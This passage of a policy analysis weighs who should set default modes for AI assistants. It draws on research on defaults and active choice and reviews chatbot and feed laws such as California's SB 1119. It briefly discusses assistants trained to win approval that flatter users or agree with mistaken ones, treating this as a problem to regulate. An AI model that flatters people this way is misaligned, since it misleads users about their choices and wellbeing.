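This can reverse if people exaggerate the effort. Suppose they act as though it were 1/β times its real size. The average net benefit for each person who stays is then

effort saved × (1 − 1/(3β))

which is negative when β is below 1/3, meaning that people exaggerate the effort more than threefold. Many of them then put up with a level that suits them badly. They would be better off with a default so unappealing that it drove them to choose for themselves.

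Bernheim and Mueller Gastell find that the better default for a simple on/off switch is the setting more people prefer, as long as those who want it on and those who want it off find switching about equally hard. This holds even if people overestimate the effort of switching. But they derive the result for cases in which switching seems so easy that nearly everyone on the wrong setting changes it, so it is a poor guide if many users never think about their settings.

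A designer might also care about people outside the conversation, such as a friend waiting for an apology. In the dial model, the best default is then above the most popular level, but not far above it. If people's ideal levels follow a bell curve with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the best default lies between 4 and 6, as long as changing the dial is easy and people don't exaggerate the effort too much. A default of 9 would help the friend less, because nearly everyone would lower it.

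### Why the data on who leaves can't settle the question

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, describe a problem for anyone who tries to find the best default from behavior alone. In their model, a person changes a setting only if

gain from changing > γ

where γ is the cost that her behavior implies. Her real cost is πγ, with π between 0 and 1. If changing the setting really takes that much time and thought, π is 1. If she simply never thinks of it, π is 0, because changing it would have cost her nothing. Records of who changes the setting can reveal γ, but not π.

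When π is low, people gain from having to choose, but when it is high enough, forcing them to choose is the worst policy, and a default that few people leave is much better. Goldin and Reck calculated that the dividing line for one employer's pension plan was 8% of the implied cost, or about $160 for the median employee. Even if employees were exaggerating the cost tenfold, which would make π 0.1, the employer should still have set a default.

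An earlier pension study by Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov found that the best default stayed much the same whatever the reason people kept it. Goldin and Reck reply that this tends to be true only when a planner has ruled out making people choose. They add that the case for requiring a choice is weaker when people who choose make mistakes.

The search-engine experiment suggests that switching software actually takes almost no effort, which favours active choice. But choosing between an assistant that agrees and one that argues takes more thought than choosing between Google and Bing.

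### When active choice beats any default

Carroll and colleagues studied a natural experiment at a company that had used active choice for its pension plan. Until November 1997, new employees received a form and had 30 days to state whether they wanted to join. The company imposed no penalty for ignoring the form, yet only 5% failed to return it. It then switched to a telephone system, where employees who did nothing stayed out of the plan.

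Three months after being hired, employees who had to state on a form whether they would join the savings plan were 28 percentage points more likely to have joined than those hired under the new telephone system. Employees under the telephone system took about thirty months to reach a similar pattern of saving. That system came with other changes that should have made the plan more attractive, so the form's true effect may have been larger.

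Carroll and colleagues then used a mathematical model to compare active choice with every possible default. Active choice does best when people procrastinate a lot and want very different things. If everyone wants roughly the same thing, a planner can make it the default. If people act promptly, they can correct a bad default when it suits them, whereas a compulsory form may arrive at an inconvenient time. But when procrastination is severe enough, active choice is best even if people's preferences differ only slightly.

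Carroll and colleagues assume in their model that people know what is best for them, so they recommend a default for decisions that ordinary people make badly, such as how to invest pension savings. A coach is a mixed case because users probably want very different things from one, and many will put off changing a setting, but few know what living with a coach is like.

Reminding people about a choice is less effective than requiring them to make it. Carroll and colleagues studied 1,503 employees at another company who had not joined its pension plan and who received a survey about their retirement saving. Over the next four months, 3.3% of those who answered the survey joined the plan, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't answer. A pop-up that users can close without choosing may have just as little effect.

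### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, 60% of users would gain 5 points of wellbeing from a mode and 40% would lose 4. Changing a setting, or answering a compulsory question about it, lowers wellbeing by 1 point. If there is a default, 70% of each group never change it, and the rest choose the setting that is better for them.

| Design | From those whom the mode helps | From those whom it harms | Average per user |
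|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | 60% × 5 = 3.00 | 40% × (70% × −4 + 30% × −1) = −1.24 | 1.76 |
| Off by default | 60% × 30% × (5 − 1) = 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Active choice, everyone chooses correctly | 60% × (5 − 1) = 2.40 | 40% × −1 = −0.40 | 2.00 |
| Active choice, a quarter choose wrongly | 60% × (75% × 5 − 1) = 1.65 | 40% × (25% × −4 − 1) = −0.80 | 0.85 |

Active choice is the best option if nobody chooses wrongly. If more than about 5% of people do, turning the mode on by default is better. Above about 28%, leaving it off by default is also better than active choice.

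The share of users who ignore their settings matters as much. If it were below 50%, turning the mode on by default would work better than even a perfect active choice, because most of the people it harmed would switch it off. In the search-engine experiment, an estimated 34% of users were persistently inattentive.

The size of the gains and losses can also change which default is better. If the mode gave the 60% only 2 points instead of 5, an "on" default would produce an average loss of 0.04 and an "off" default a gain of 0.18. Yet 12% of users would leave the "on" default and 18% would leave the "off" default, so a provider that tried to minimize departures would choose "on", the worse default.

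The example also shows why Goldin and Reck's π matters. Suppose the 70% ignore their settings because they would really lose 6 points each by making this decision, more than they could gain by changing anything. Their behavior under either default would look the same, and the averages would still be 1.76 and 0.72. But active choice would now produce an average loss of 1.5 points, because it would force them to decide.

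To rank the designs for a real product, a provider would have to know how many people benefit or are harmed and by how much, how many ignore the setting, how much of a burden it is to decide, and how often people decide wrongly. None of the experiments or company records described so far measures all of this for an AI wellbeing mode.

### Providers

The best argument for letting providers decide is that they know the most. They can test two defaults on randomly chosen users, limit a mode to conversations about personal problems, and fix a mistake within days. They can also publish their intentions, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a public reference point that people can criticize and help improve.

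The main objection to letting providers set the default is that a provider may lose money by choosing the one that is best for its users. Competition doesn't necessarily correct this. Sunstein and Thaler note that a cafeteria with healthy but terrible food won't do well against competitors, so its director can't stray too far from what customers want. But when people mistake flattery for good advice, competition may reward the provider that flatters them most.

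Published rules are more useful if outsiders can compare them with what the assistant does. Anderson and colleagues want providers to state whether each mode aims for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. They also want providers to repeat the same tests after every major update and report whether the assistant has become more agreeable. A provider that did this could still choose a self-serving default, but would find it harder to hide that choice.

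### Users

Letting users choose respects their autonomy, and Carroll and colleagues point out that active choice makes people think about a problem without presupposing the answer. The act of choosing may also have value. Lemken cites research in which people saw donors as less intrinsically motivated when a default had influenced the donation. Someone who picks a coach may similarly come to see herself as someone who wants honest advice. The experiments on emotional support found that people got more from an AI they had chosen.

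However, people get tired of choosing. One screen is a small burden, but new users may also have to make decisions about privacy, memory and personality. They probably opened the app to get something done, so they may press whichever button gets them to the chat fastest. They also know little about either mode on the first day, and in the invented example, active choice was worse than a default even when only a small share of users chose wrongly.

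Asking her after a trial would help with the second problem, but two weeks with the coach would also make her more used to it. A fairer design would give each user a week with each mode, in random order, before asking, although everyone would then have to spend a week with an assistant they may not want. The experiment in which people tried three unlabelled models came close to this design, but they spent only three turns with each.

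### Governments

Voters can remove a government but not the managers of an AI company. A government can also bind every provider at once, while a company that made a coach the default on its own could lose customers to a more agreeable rival. Some legislatures already require certain defaults for chatbots and social media feeds.

Laws are an imprecise way to set defaults. An inspector can check whether a reminder appears after an hour more easily than whether an assistant disagrees with people when it should. Legislators will therefore tend to require the features that are easiest to define, whether or not these do the most good. Sunstein and Thaler accept that governments face less market discipline than companies and can be captured by narrow interests.

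A government that decided how an assistant should challenge people's beliefs would also have a way to influence their politics. Procedural rules carry less of this risk. A legislature could require providers to ask users which mode they want, or to publish how many people switch away from each default, without deciding what the assistant should say.

### Public input and independent bodies

A provider could also consult the public, which might make its decisions more legitimate. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same replies by applying the Model Spec.

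The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes drawn from these disagreements, put off others and rejected the rest. It revised its guidelines on political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).

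The 80% figure doesn't mean that four in five people endorsed OpenAI's rules, because participants never reviewed the document itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. The sample was small and excluded anyone who couldn't read English. OpenAI also chose the prompts, kept the final say and did not check its proposed changes with the participants.

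A later paper by members of the same team shows that an average can hide conflicting preferences. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned participants' opinions into criteria for scoring replies. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants gave positive ratings both to leaving out moral or religious commentary and to including relevant Islamic context. The researchers also made a shorter list of up to four compatible criteria per prompt, but warn that it often reflects the group's dominant views.

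They then tested the scores on new replies with 982 people. The scores matched the group's combined ranking in about three-quarters of comparisons, but matched an individual's preference only a little over 60% of the time (guessing would get 50%). A default that reflects average opinion could therefore be wrong for many users.

This kind of survey has another weakness when applied to a wellbeing mode, because participants judged replies on the spot. Anderson and colleagues object to companies training assistants on such immediate judgments. The replies were addressed to an imaginary user, so flattery may have swayed participants less. Even so, it would be better to give a representative panel several weeks with each mode before asking which one should be the default.

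An independent body could organize such a panel or audit the provider's own tests. The Oakland settlement gives an auditor this kind of role for Meta's interruptions. An auditor has no advertising income to protect, but it needs access to company data, and somebody has to appoint and pay it. If the provider appoints and pays the auditor, users have little more reason to trust the auditor than to trust the provider.

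### The paternalism objection

Sunstein and Thaler call a policy paternalistic if it tries to influence people's choices in a way that will make them better off. They defend "libertarian paternalism", which steers people but leaves them free to choose otherwise. A wellbeing mode that an adult can switch off fits this description.

One objection is that a default influences people without engaging their judgment. A user who never notices the setting hasn't agreed to it, even if she could have switched it off. Telling users about the default partly answers this objection, and Lemken's review suggests that defaults work about as well when people know about them. A provider could tell users on the first screen that the assistant will sometimes disagree with them and show them how to turn this off, though some would still ignore the message.

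Another objection is that people disagree about whether a good life requires more ambition, more patience or fewer breakups, and a company that trains a coach has to take a position on some of this. Anderson and colleagues agree that this is a real concern, but reply that users would choose the mode, could overrule or leave it, and would get reasons for its challenges. They add that the aim is not to enforce one moral doctrine.

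Anderson and colleagues admit that this doesn't remove all paternalism, since defaults and labels still steer people, and they want auditors to examine both. Their reply is convincing for the opt-in mode they propose, but less so if a provider turns the mode on for everyone. Users could still leave and would still get reasons, but those who never opened the settings would not have chosen it. Anderson and colleagues say explicitly that the ordinary assistant can remain the default, so their answer to the paternalism objection can't justify replacing it.

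Sunstein's defence of defaults depends on people being able to opt out easily. In a blog post, *Libertarian Paternalism and the “Yeah, Whatever” Heuristic*, he calls many of his and Thaler's proposals "one-click paternalism" for this reason. But an easy opt-out protects only the people who use it. In the invented example, users lose 1 point by opting out, yet 28% of all users stay in a mode that makes them lose 4.

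An essay in Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes the "new paternalists" for presenting paternalism as inevitable. This is a fair criticism of the cafeteria example, because the director has to put some food first but doesn't have to choose the order to improve her customers. A provider can also try to work out what each user would want and set the default accordingly, even if its guess is imperfect. But an assistant trained to win approval doesn't meet that standard either, so keeping the present default isn't automatically less intrusive.

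The same essay warns of a slippery slope in which each small step makes the next look moderate, until even compulsory saving with no way out seems like the "reasonable middle". Its example is smoking bans, which began on aeroplanes, spread to bars and became much broader in some cities. Instagram's limits for teenagers followed a similar path, from an opt-in reminder to a default reminder and then to a locked two-hour limit. But lawsuits over alleged harm drove the last step, and it applies to minors, so the sequence doesn't show that a mild default for adults would lead to a compulsory setting.

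There is also the practical objection that imposing a coach on someone who doesn't want it might make her less willing to accept good advice. Anderson and colleagues cite research on reactance, the tendency to resist pressure on one's freedom, and note that heavy-handed guidance can make people use a product less.

For adults, these objections are stronger when the feature is more demanding. A provider can reasonably turn on one extra question before personal advice, as long as it tells people and lets them switch it off, since few would lose much if the provider had misjudged them. It should turn on a coach that regularly contradicts the user only if she agrees, preferably after trying it. The provider is best placed to design both features, but outsiders should check how it words the choice and what happens to people who never make one.

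### Children and teenagers

Anderson and colleagues open their paper with three examples of good guidance: a parent who doesn't give in to every request for candy, a therapist who questions a client's story, and a mentor who criticizes bad ideas. Adults can choose their therapists and mentors and can leave them, whereas children can't choose or leave their parents. Most people also accept that a parent may overrule a child for the child's own good.

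Sunstein and Thaler ask whether anyone would object to an elementary school cafeteria that put fruit before dessert, and whether the question is different for adults. One difference is that an adult's view of what is good for her counts for more than a ten-year-old's. This makes the "as judged by themselves" standard harder to apply to children, since a thirteen-year-old who hates a tutoring mode may be grateful for it at eighteen, or may still think it was a waste of time. The case for overruling a teenager weakens with age, so a setting that suits a thirteen-year-old may be hard to defend for a seventeen-year-old.

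Parents have the strongest claim to decide for younger children, because they are responsible for them and usually know whether their child needs to be pushed or comforted. But few parents use the controls they already have, so in practice the provider or legislature that picks the default decides for most families.

Parents' and teenagers' interests can also conflict. A teenager may want advice about a parent, or be afraid of one. Giving parents control over a setting doesn't require giving them access to the conversations, and a provider should keep the two separate.

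Schools have a narrower claim to set the default. A teacher knows what an assignment is for and can tell whether a student should get hints or a full solution. A school can also give a whole class the same tutor, so that no student falls behind classmates who get full solutions. It can then use an exam to check whether the tutor helped. But a school has little claim to decide how an assistant talks to a student about friendships, and its settings stop applying when the student uses a personal account at home.

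Whoever sets the default for minors also has to decide whether to lock it. The invented example shows that this depends on who would switch the mode off. If nobody could leave the mode, the average gain would be 60% × 5 − 40% × 4 = 1.4 points, less than the 1.76 points from an "on" default that users can change. The lock lowers the average because everyone who leaves in the example is better off without the mode. But if the 30% who open the settings all switched the mode off, including those it would have helped, the average without a lock would fall to 0.68 points, and the lock would be the better design.

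Homework is probably closer to the second case. A student with a deadline has a strong reason to leave a tutoring mode whether or not it is good for her, and students who used the plain chatbot in the Turkish trial didn't realize they had learned less. It is much less clear that teenagers who leave a coaching mode for personal advice are making a mistake. A parent or school therefore has a better case for locking a tutor during homework than for locking a coach that comments on a teenager's life.

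## Laws that already fix defaults for chatbots and feeds

Starting July 1, 2027, California's SB 1119 requires companies that let children use their companion chatbots to limit them to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent may change those limits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 10, 2026.

Most other laws on chatbot and social media defaults also concern minors. They mainly deal with time, notifications and personalized feeds, and none of them requires an assistant to act as a coach.

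| Law | What companies must do | Who can switch it off | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Remind known minors to take a break from a chatbot at least every three hours | Not specified | In force since January 2026, but SB 1119 deletes this duty |
| California SB 1119 | Limit minors' time with a chatbot | Only a parent | Limits begin in July 2027 |
| New York's AI companion law | Tell every user, at the start and at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human | Nobody | In force since November 2025 |
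| California SB 976 | Give minors no personalized feed | Only a parent | Mostly survived a court challenge in 2025; age checks due in January 2027 |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Give minors no personalized feed | Only a parent | Takes effect 180 days after the attorney general issues final rules |
| Virginia SB 854 | Limit under-16s to one hour a day on each social media service | Only a parent | A federal judge blocked enforcement in early 2026 |
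| EU guidelines on minors | Make accounts private and turn off features that encourage overuse | Often the minor | Non-binding guidance since July 2025 |

China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. They called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use for users of any age, a shorter interval than California and New York chose. The final rules took effect in July 2026.

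### From a reminder to a locked limit

California defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. This definition is broad enough to include general assistants such as ChatGPT. In *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, Lecher (2026) names OpenAI among the companies that could face liability under SB 1119.

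California began with a mild rule, SB 243. A company that knows a user is a minor must "by default" show a clear notice at least every three hours in "continuing" interactions, according to ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. The notice must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. An earlier draft would have gone further by barring companies from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*. Technology trade groups opposed that draft, and the final law left those restrictions out.

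Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025, AB 1064, because he thought it could amount to a ban on chatbots for young people. In his veto message, which appears in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he promised to work on a new bill the following year. SB 1119 was the result. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the full text, which sets four defaults for users under 18:

- The chatbot does not use earlier conversations in later ones. (The rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds.)
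- It sends no push notifications.
- One continuous session lasts at most an hour.
- Total time with the company's companion chatbots is at most two hours a day.

A parent can adjust each of these four defaults through a linked account, and without one they stay as they are. Since few parents use such controls on social media, most teenagers would probably keep all four. To increase their use, the law requires companies to promote parental controls actively and to test every two years whether children and parents can find and use them. It also bans "dark patterns" in these controls, which are designs that undermine a user's ability to choose. The ban addresses some of the methods banks used to get customers to give up their overdraft protection.

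Under the memory rule, a coaching chatbot couldn't by default remind a 15-year-old in California of a goal they set months earlier, because it would have to draw on an old conversation. The law allows memory that is necessary for user preferences, so a company might be able to store the goal as a setting. Still, a law meant to limit emotional attachment to chatbots can easily make long-term guidance harder too.

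SB 1119 also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from giving minors "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, or trying to discourage them from taking breaks. Parents can't waive these duties. Of all the rules in these laws, these come closest to requiring part of a wellbeing mode, though a chatbot could avoid excessive praise and still agree with everything a teenager proposes.

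A company that chooses not to determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone, and may not change the locked settings until it actually knows that a user is an adult. Adults could therefore run into the one-hour limit. Most large companies will presumably check ages to avoid this.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could cost a company up to $500 million, so it has much more reason to comply than if it risked only bad publicity.

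SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, including the break reminder, and sets no later date for the deletion. Most California laws take effect on January 1 of the following year, according to GovBuddy, so the old reminder duty appears to end on January 1, 2027, six months before the new limits begin.

### How few teenagers a three-hour reminder reaches

OpenAI supported SB 1119, and its own figures suggest that the time limits would affect few of its teenage users. In its first report on teen use, the company said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that under 2% of them chat for more than three hours straight (*OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, Reuters via Geo News, 2026).

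A three-hour reminder would therefore reach fewer than 20 out of 1,000 teenagers, and the number may be lower on a typical day. Geo News does not give the period that the 2% covers. If it covers a month, and each of those teenagers had only one such session, about one in 1,500 teenagers would see the reminder on an average day.

The average also limits how many teenagers a shorter trigger could reach. If teenagers average 15 minutes a day, no more than a quarter of them can spend an hour or more, because a quarter of them at 60 minutes already produces that average with everyone else at zero. In general,

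largest possible share reaching a limit = average daily time ÷ limit

| Daily time on ChatGPT | Largest possible share of teenagers who reach it |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25% |
| 90 minutes | 17% |
| 2 hours | 12.5% |
| 3 hours | 8.3% |

These are upper bounds, and the real shares are probably much lower, as OpenAI's figure of 2% for three hours suggests. At least seven in eight teenagers would therefore not reach a two-hour daily limit on an average day.

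However, a three-hour reminder could still be worthwhile if it helped the few teenagers who reach it, who may be the ones a legislature most wants to protect. If 2% of teenagers spent three hours on the same day, they would add 3.6 minutes (2% × 180) to the average for all teenagers, about a quarter of the 15-minute average. Heavier use was also associated with loneliness and dependence in the 28-day ChatGPT trial.

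The main problem with the legally required reminder is that it arrives late and is easy to ignore. OpenAI's own reminder for teenagers comes sooner, after 90 minutes. In nearly half of the teen conversations in which a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI presents this as a sign that the reminders work, but some of those teenagers would have stopped anyway after such a long session. If 40% would have stopped within the same five minutes without a reminder, then the reminder changed what happened in only about one in ten conversations. OpenAI could measure the effect by withholding the reminder from a random group of teenagers.

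"Continuing" interactions are also hard to define. Tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute suggest that each new chat resets the timer for ChatGPT's own reminder. If the three hours were counted the same way, a teenager could use ChatGPT all evening without reaching them. SB 1119 partly avoids this problem by adding up the whole day's use.

Time triggers don't address bad advice in a short conversation. A teenager who asks whether to drop a friend could get a harmful answer in the first minute, which is when a coach would have to do most of its job.

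### Feeds for minors and the free-speech cases

Social media laws have faced more court challenges than chatbot laws, and the rulings show which kinds of default are likely to survive in the United States. California's SB 976 bars companies from showing an "addictive feed", one that selects posts using information about the user, to anyone they know is a minor, unless a parent consents. CalMatters Digital Democracy's *AB 1709* (2026) summarizes this duty as existing law. From January 1, 2027, companies must also work out which users are minors. SB 976 also requires several settings that only a parent can change, including private accounts, hidden "like" counts and a one-hour daily limit on personalized feeds.

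Before the governor signed the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that it unconstitutionally burdened access to lawful content, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs California bill to limit ‘addictive’ social media feeds for kids* (2024). NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, then sued under the First Amendment.

In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let most of the challenged provisions stand. It didn't decide that every personalized feed falls outside the First Amendment. Whether a feed expresses a company's own message depends on how its algorithm works, and the judges held that NetChoice could not argue that point on behalf of all its members. Individual companies could still bring their own cases.

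The court upheld the private-account default but blocked the default that hid "like" counts. A rule that singles out particular content must pass strict scrutiny, which means the government must show there is no less restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. California failed that test even though a parent could have turned the counts back on, so a default can violate the First Amendment without forbidding anything outright.

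Virginia's law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, limits users under 16 to one hour a day on each social media service unless a parent raises or lowers the limit. NetChoice sued again, and in February a federal judge temporarily barred the state from enforcing the law against NetChoice's members, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. Virginia's limit applies to the whole service, including news, religion and politics, while California's one-hour limit applies only to personalized feeds, so a minor there can still look up a video or read a friend's posts after the hour is over. That difference helps explain the two results, although the courts also heard different arguments.

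California's AB 1709, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 1119, goes beyond defaults. A social media company may keep its under-16 users only if it turns off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for them, Lecher reports. Meta had agreed to similar changes in its settlement with the states, according to KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026).

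Two digital rights groups disagree about the final bill. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had helped to turn an outright ban on accounts into a ban on features, praised the legislature for preserving young people's access (EPIC (2026)). The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in *Amending AB 1709 Doesn’t Fix It* (2026) that the amended bill was still a ban on social media for under-16s and threatened the privacy and free speech of all Californians. The law's effect depends largely on how broadly regulators and courts interpret "addictive features". It will preserve access if platforms can keep their teenage users by removing features such as autoplay, but it will work like a ban if hardly any platform can operate without the listed features.

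Courts have settled less about chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat Character.AI's output as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. If other courts do treat chatbot replies as speech, a time limit will probably be easier to defend than a rule against flattery, because the limit applies whatever the chatbot writes. A law requiring assistants to challenge adults' opinions would be even harder to defend.

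### The European approach

The European Union relies more on defaults that users can change. Under the Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, services that minors can use must protect their privacy, safety and security. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on this duty recommend that platforms make minors' accounts private by default and switch off autoplay, push notifications and other features that encourage excessive use. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform is meeting its legal duty.

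Two other parts of the act also cover adults. Platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems in their terms and conditions. The largest platforms must also offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user. The second duty resembles the proposal by Anderson and colleagues, since the company must offer an alternative but may leave it off by default.

Facebook and Instagram let people choose a feed without profiling, but switched them back to the profiled one when they reopened the app or moved to another section. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice last. Meta appealed. In the coverage formula, this automatic return reduces persistence to almost nothing, whatever the uptake. A law that requires providers to offer a wellbeing mode would also need to make the user's choice last, or providers could switch the mode off after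 every chat.

The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law on manipulative and addictive design, which it planned to propose in late 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to approve it, so it is unlikely to change anyone's settings for some years.

### Comparing the legal instruments

A legislature that wants to promote wellbeing features has four main options:

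| Instrument | Existing example | Whom it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required reminder | SB 243 | Users who stay long enough to see it | They can ignore it |
| Default that the user can change | EU guidelines | Everyone who doesn't switch it off | Companies can steer people out of it |
| Locked default | SB 1119 | Nearly every minor the company identifies | It also binds those it doesn't suit |
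| Duty to disclose what a mode is optimized for | EU rules on feeds, in part | People who read the disclosure | It leaves the product unchanged |

A required reminder is the easiest measure to write into law and the cheapest to comply with, but it is also the easiest to make useless, since a company can satisfy the law with a notice that users dismiss without reading. TikTok's 60-minute prompt reached most teenagers but apparently did little to reduce their use. A legislature could require more, such as an earlier reminder or a short pause before the user can continue.

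For adults, a changeable default suits mild features, for the reasons given in the last section. It only works if the law also covers what happens after the first screen, for instance by banning companies from repeatedly asking users to switch the feature off.

A locked default prevents steering, because a teenager can't be talked into changing a setting she isn't allowed to change. Most teenagers would also barely notice a locked time limit, since they never come near two hours of use. But the limit can harm the heavy users it does affect. SB 1119's limits make no exception for homework, so a student could run out of time in the middle of an essay. A teenager who has nobody else to talk to late at night could lose access during a bad conversation. A parent can raise the limit in advance, but only if they know about it and have linked an account. Locks also require age checks, which affect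 adults' privacy, and a lock doesn't work when a child passes for an adult.

Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode aims for. Such a duty would leave adults free to choose, and the government would not have to decide what good advice is. None of the American laws in the first table requires this. SB 1119 makes companies publish a child safety policy that describes their default settings, but not what they trained the chatbot to achieve. Few users would read the disclosures, and a provider could satisfy a loosely worded duty by writing that its assistant aims to be "helpful". The duty would be more useful if it covered numbers that journalists and researchers could compare, such as how often each mode agrees with users who are wrong.

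### Evidence on whether the laws work

There appears to be no published evaluation of whether any of these laws has improved young people's wellbeing, or of how much each has changed their use of chatbots or feeds. Most of the laws are too new to have been evaluated, and courts have delayed others.

In December 2025, Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms. Companies closed 4.7 million accounts, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1709* (2026). The closures show that companies responded to the law, but not how many teenagers opened new accounts with a false age or whether those who stayed off were happier.

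SB 1119 will generate some evidence, because independent auditors must describe how companies tested whether their protections work. But the first audits aren't due until January 2029, and companies with under $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The public will see only a high-level summary, and any full report that the attorney general obtains stays confidential.

SB 976 would have provided more useful figures, because it required social media companies to publish every year how many minors used their services, how many had a parent's consent for a personalized feed, and how many had the protective settings on or off. A federal judge blocked that requirement in December 2024 because it probably violated the First Amendment.
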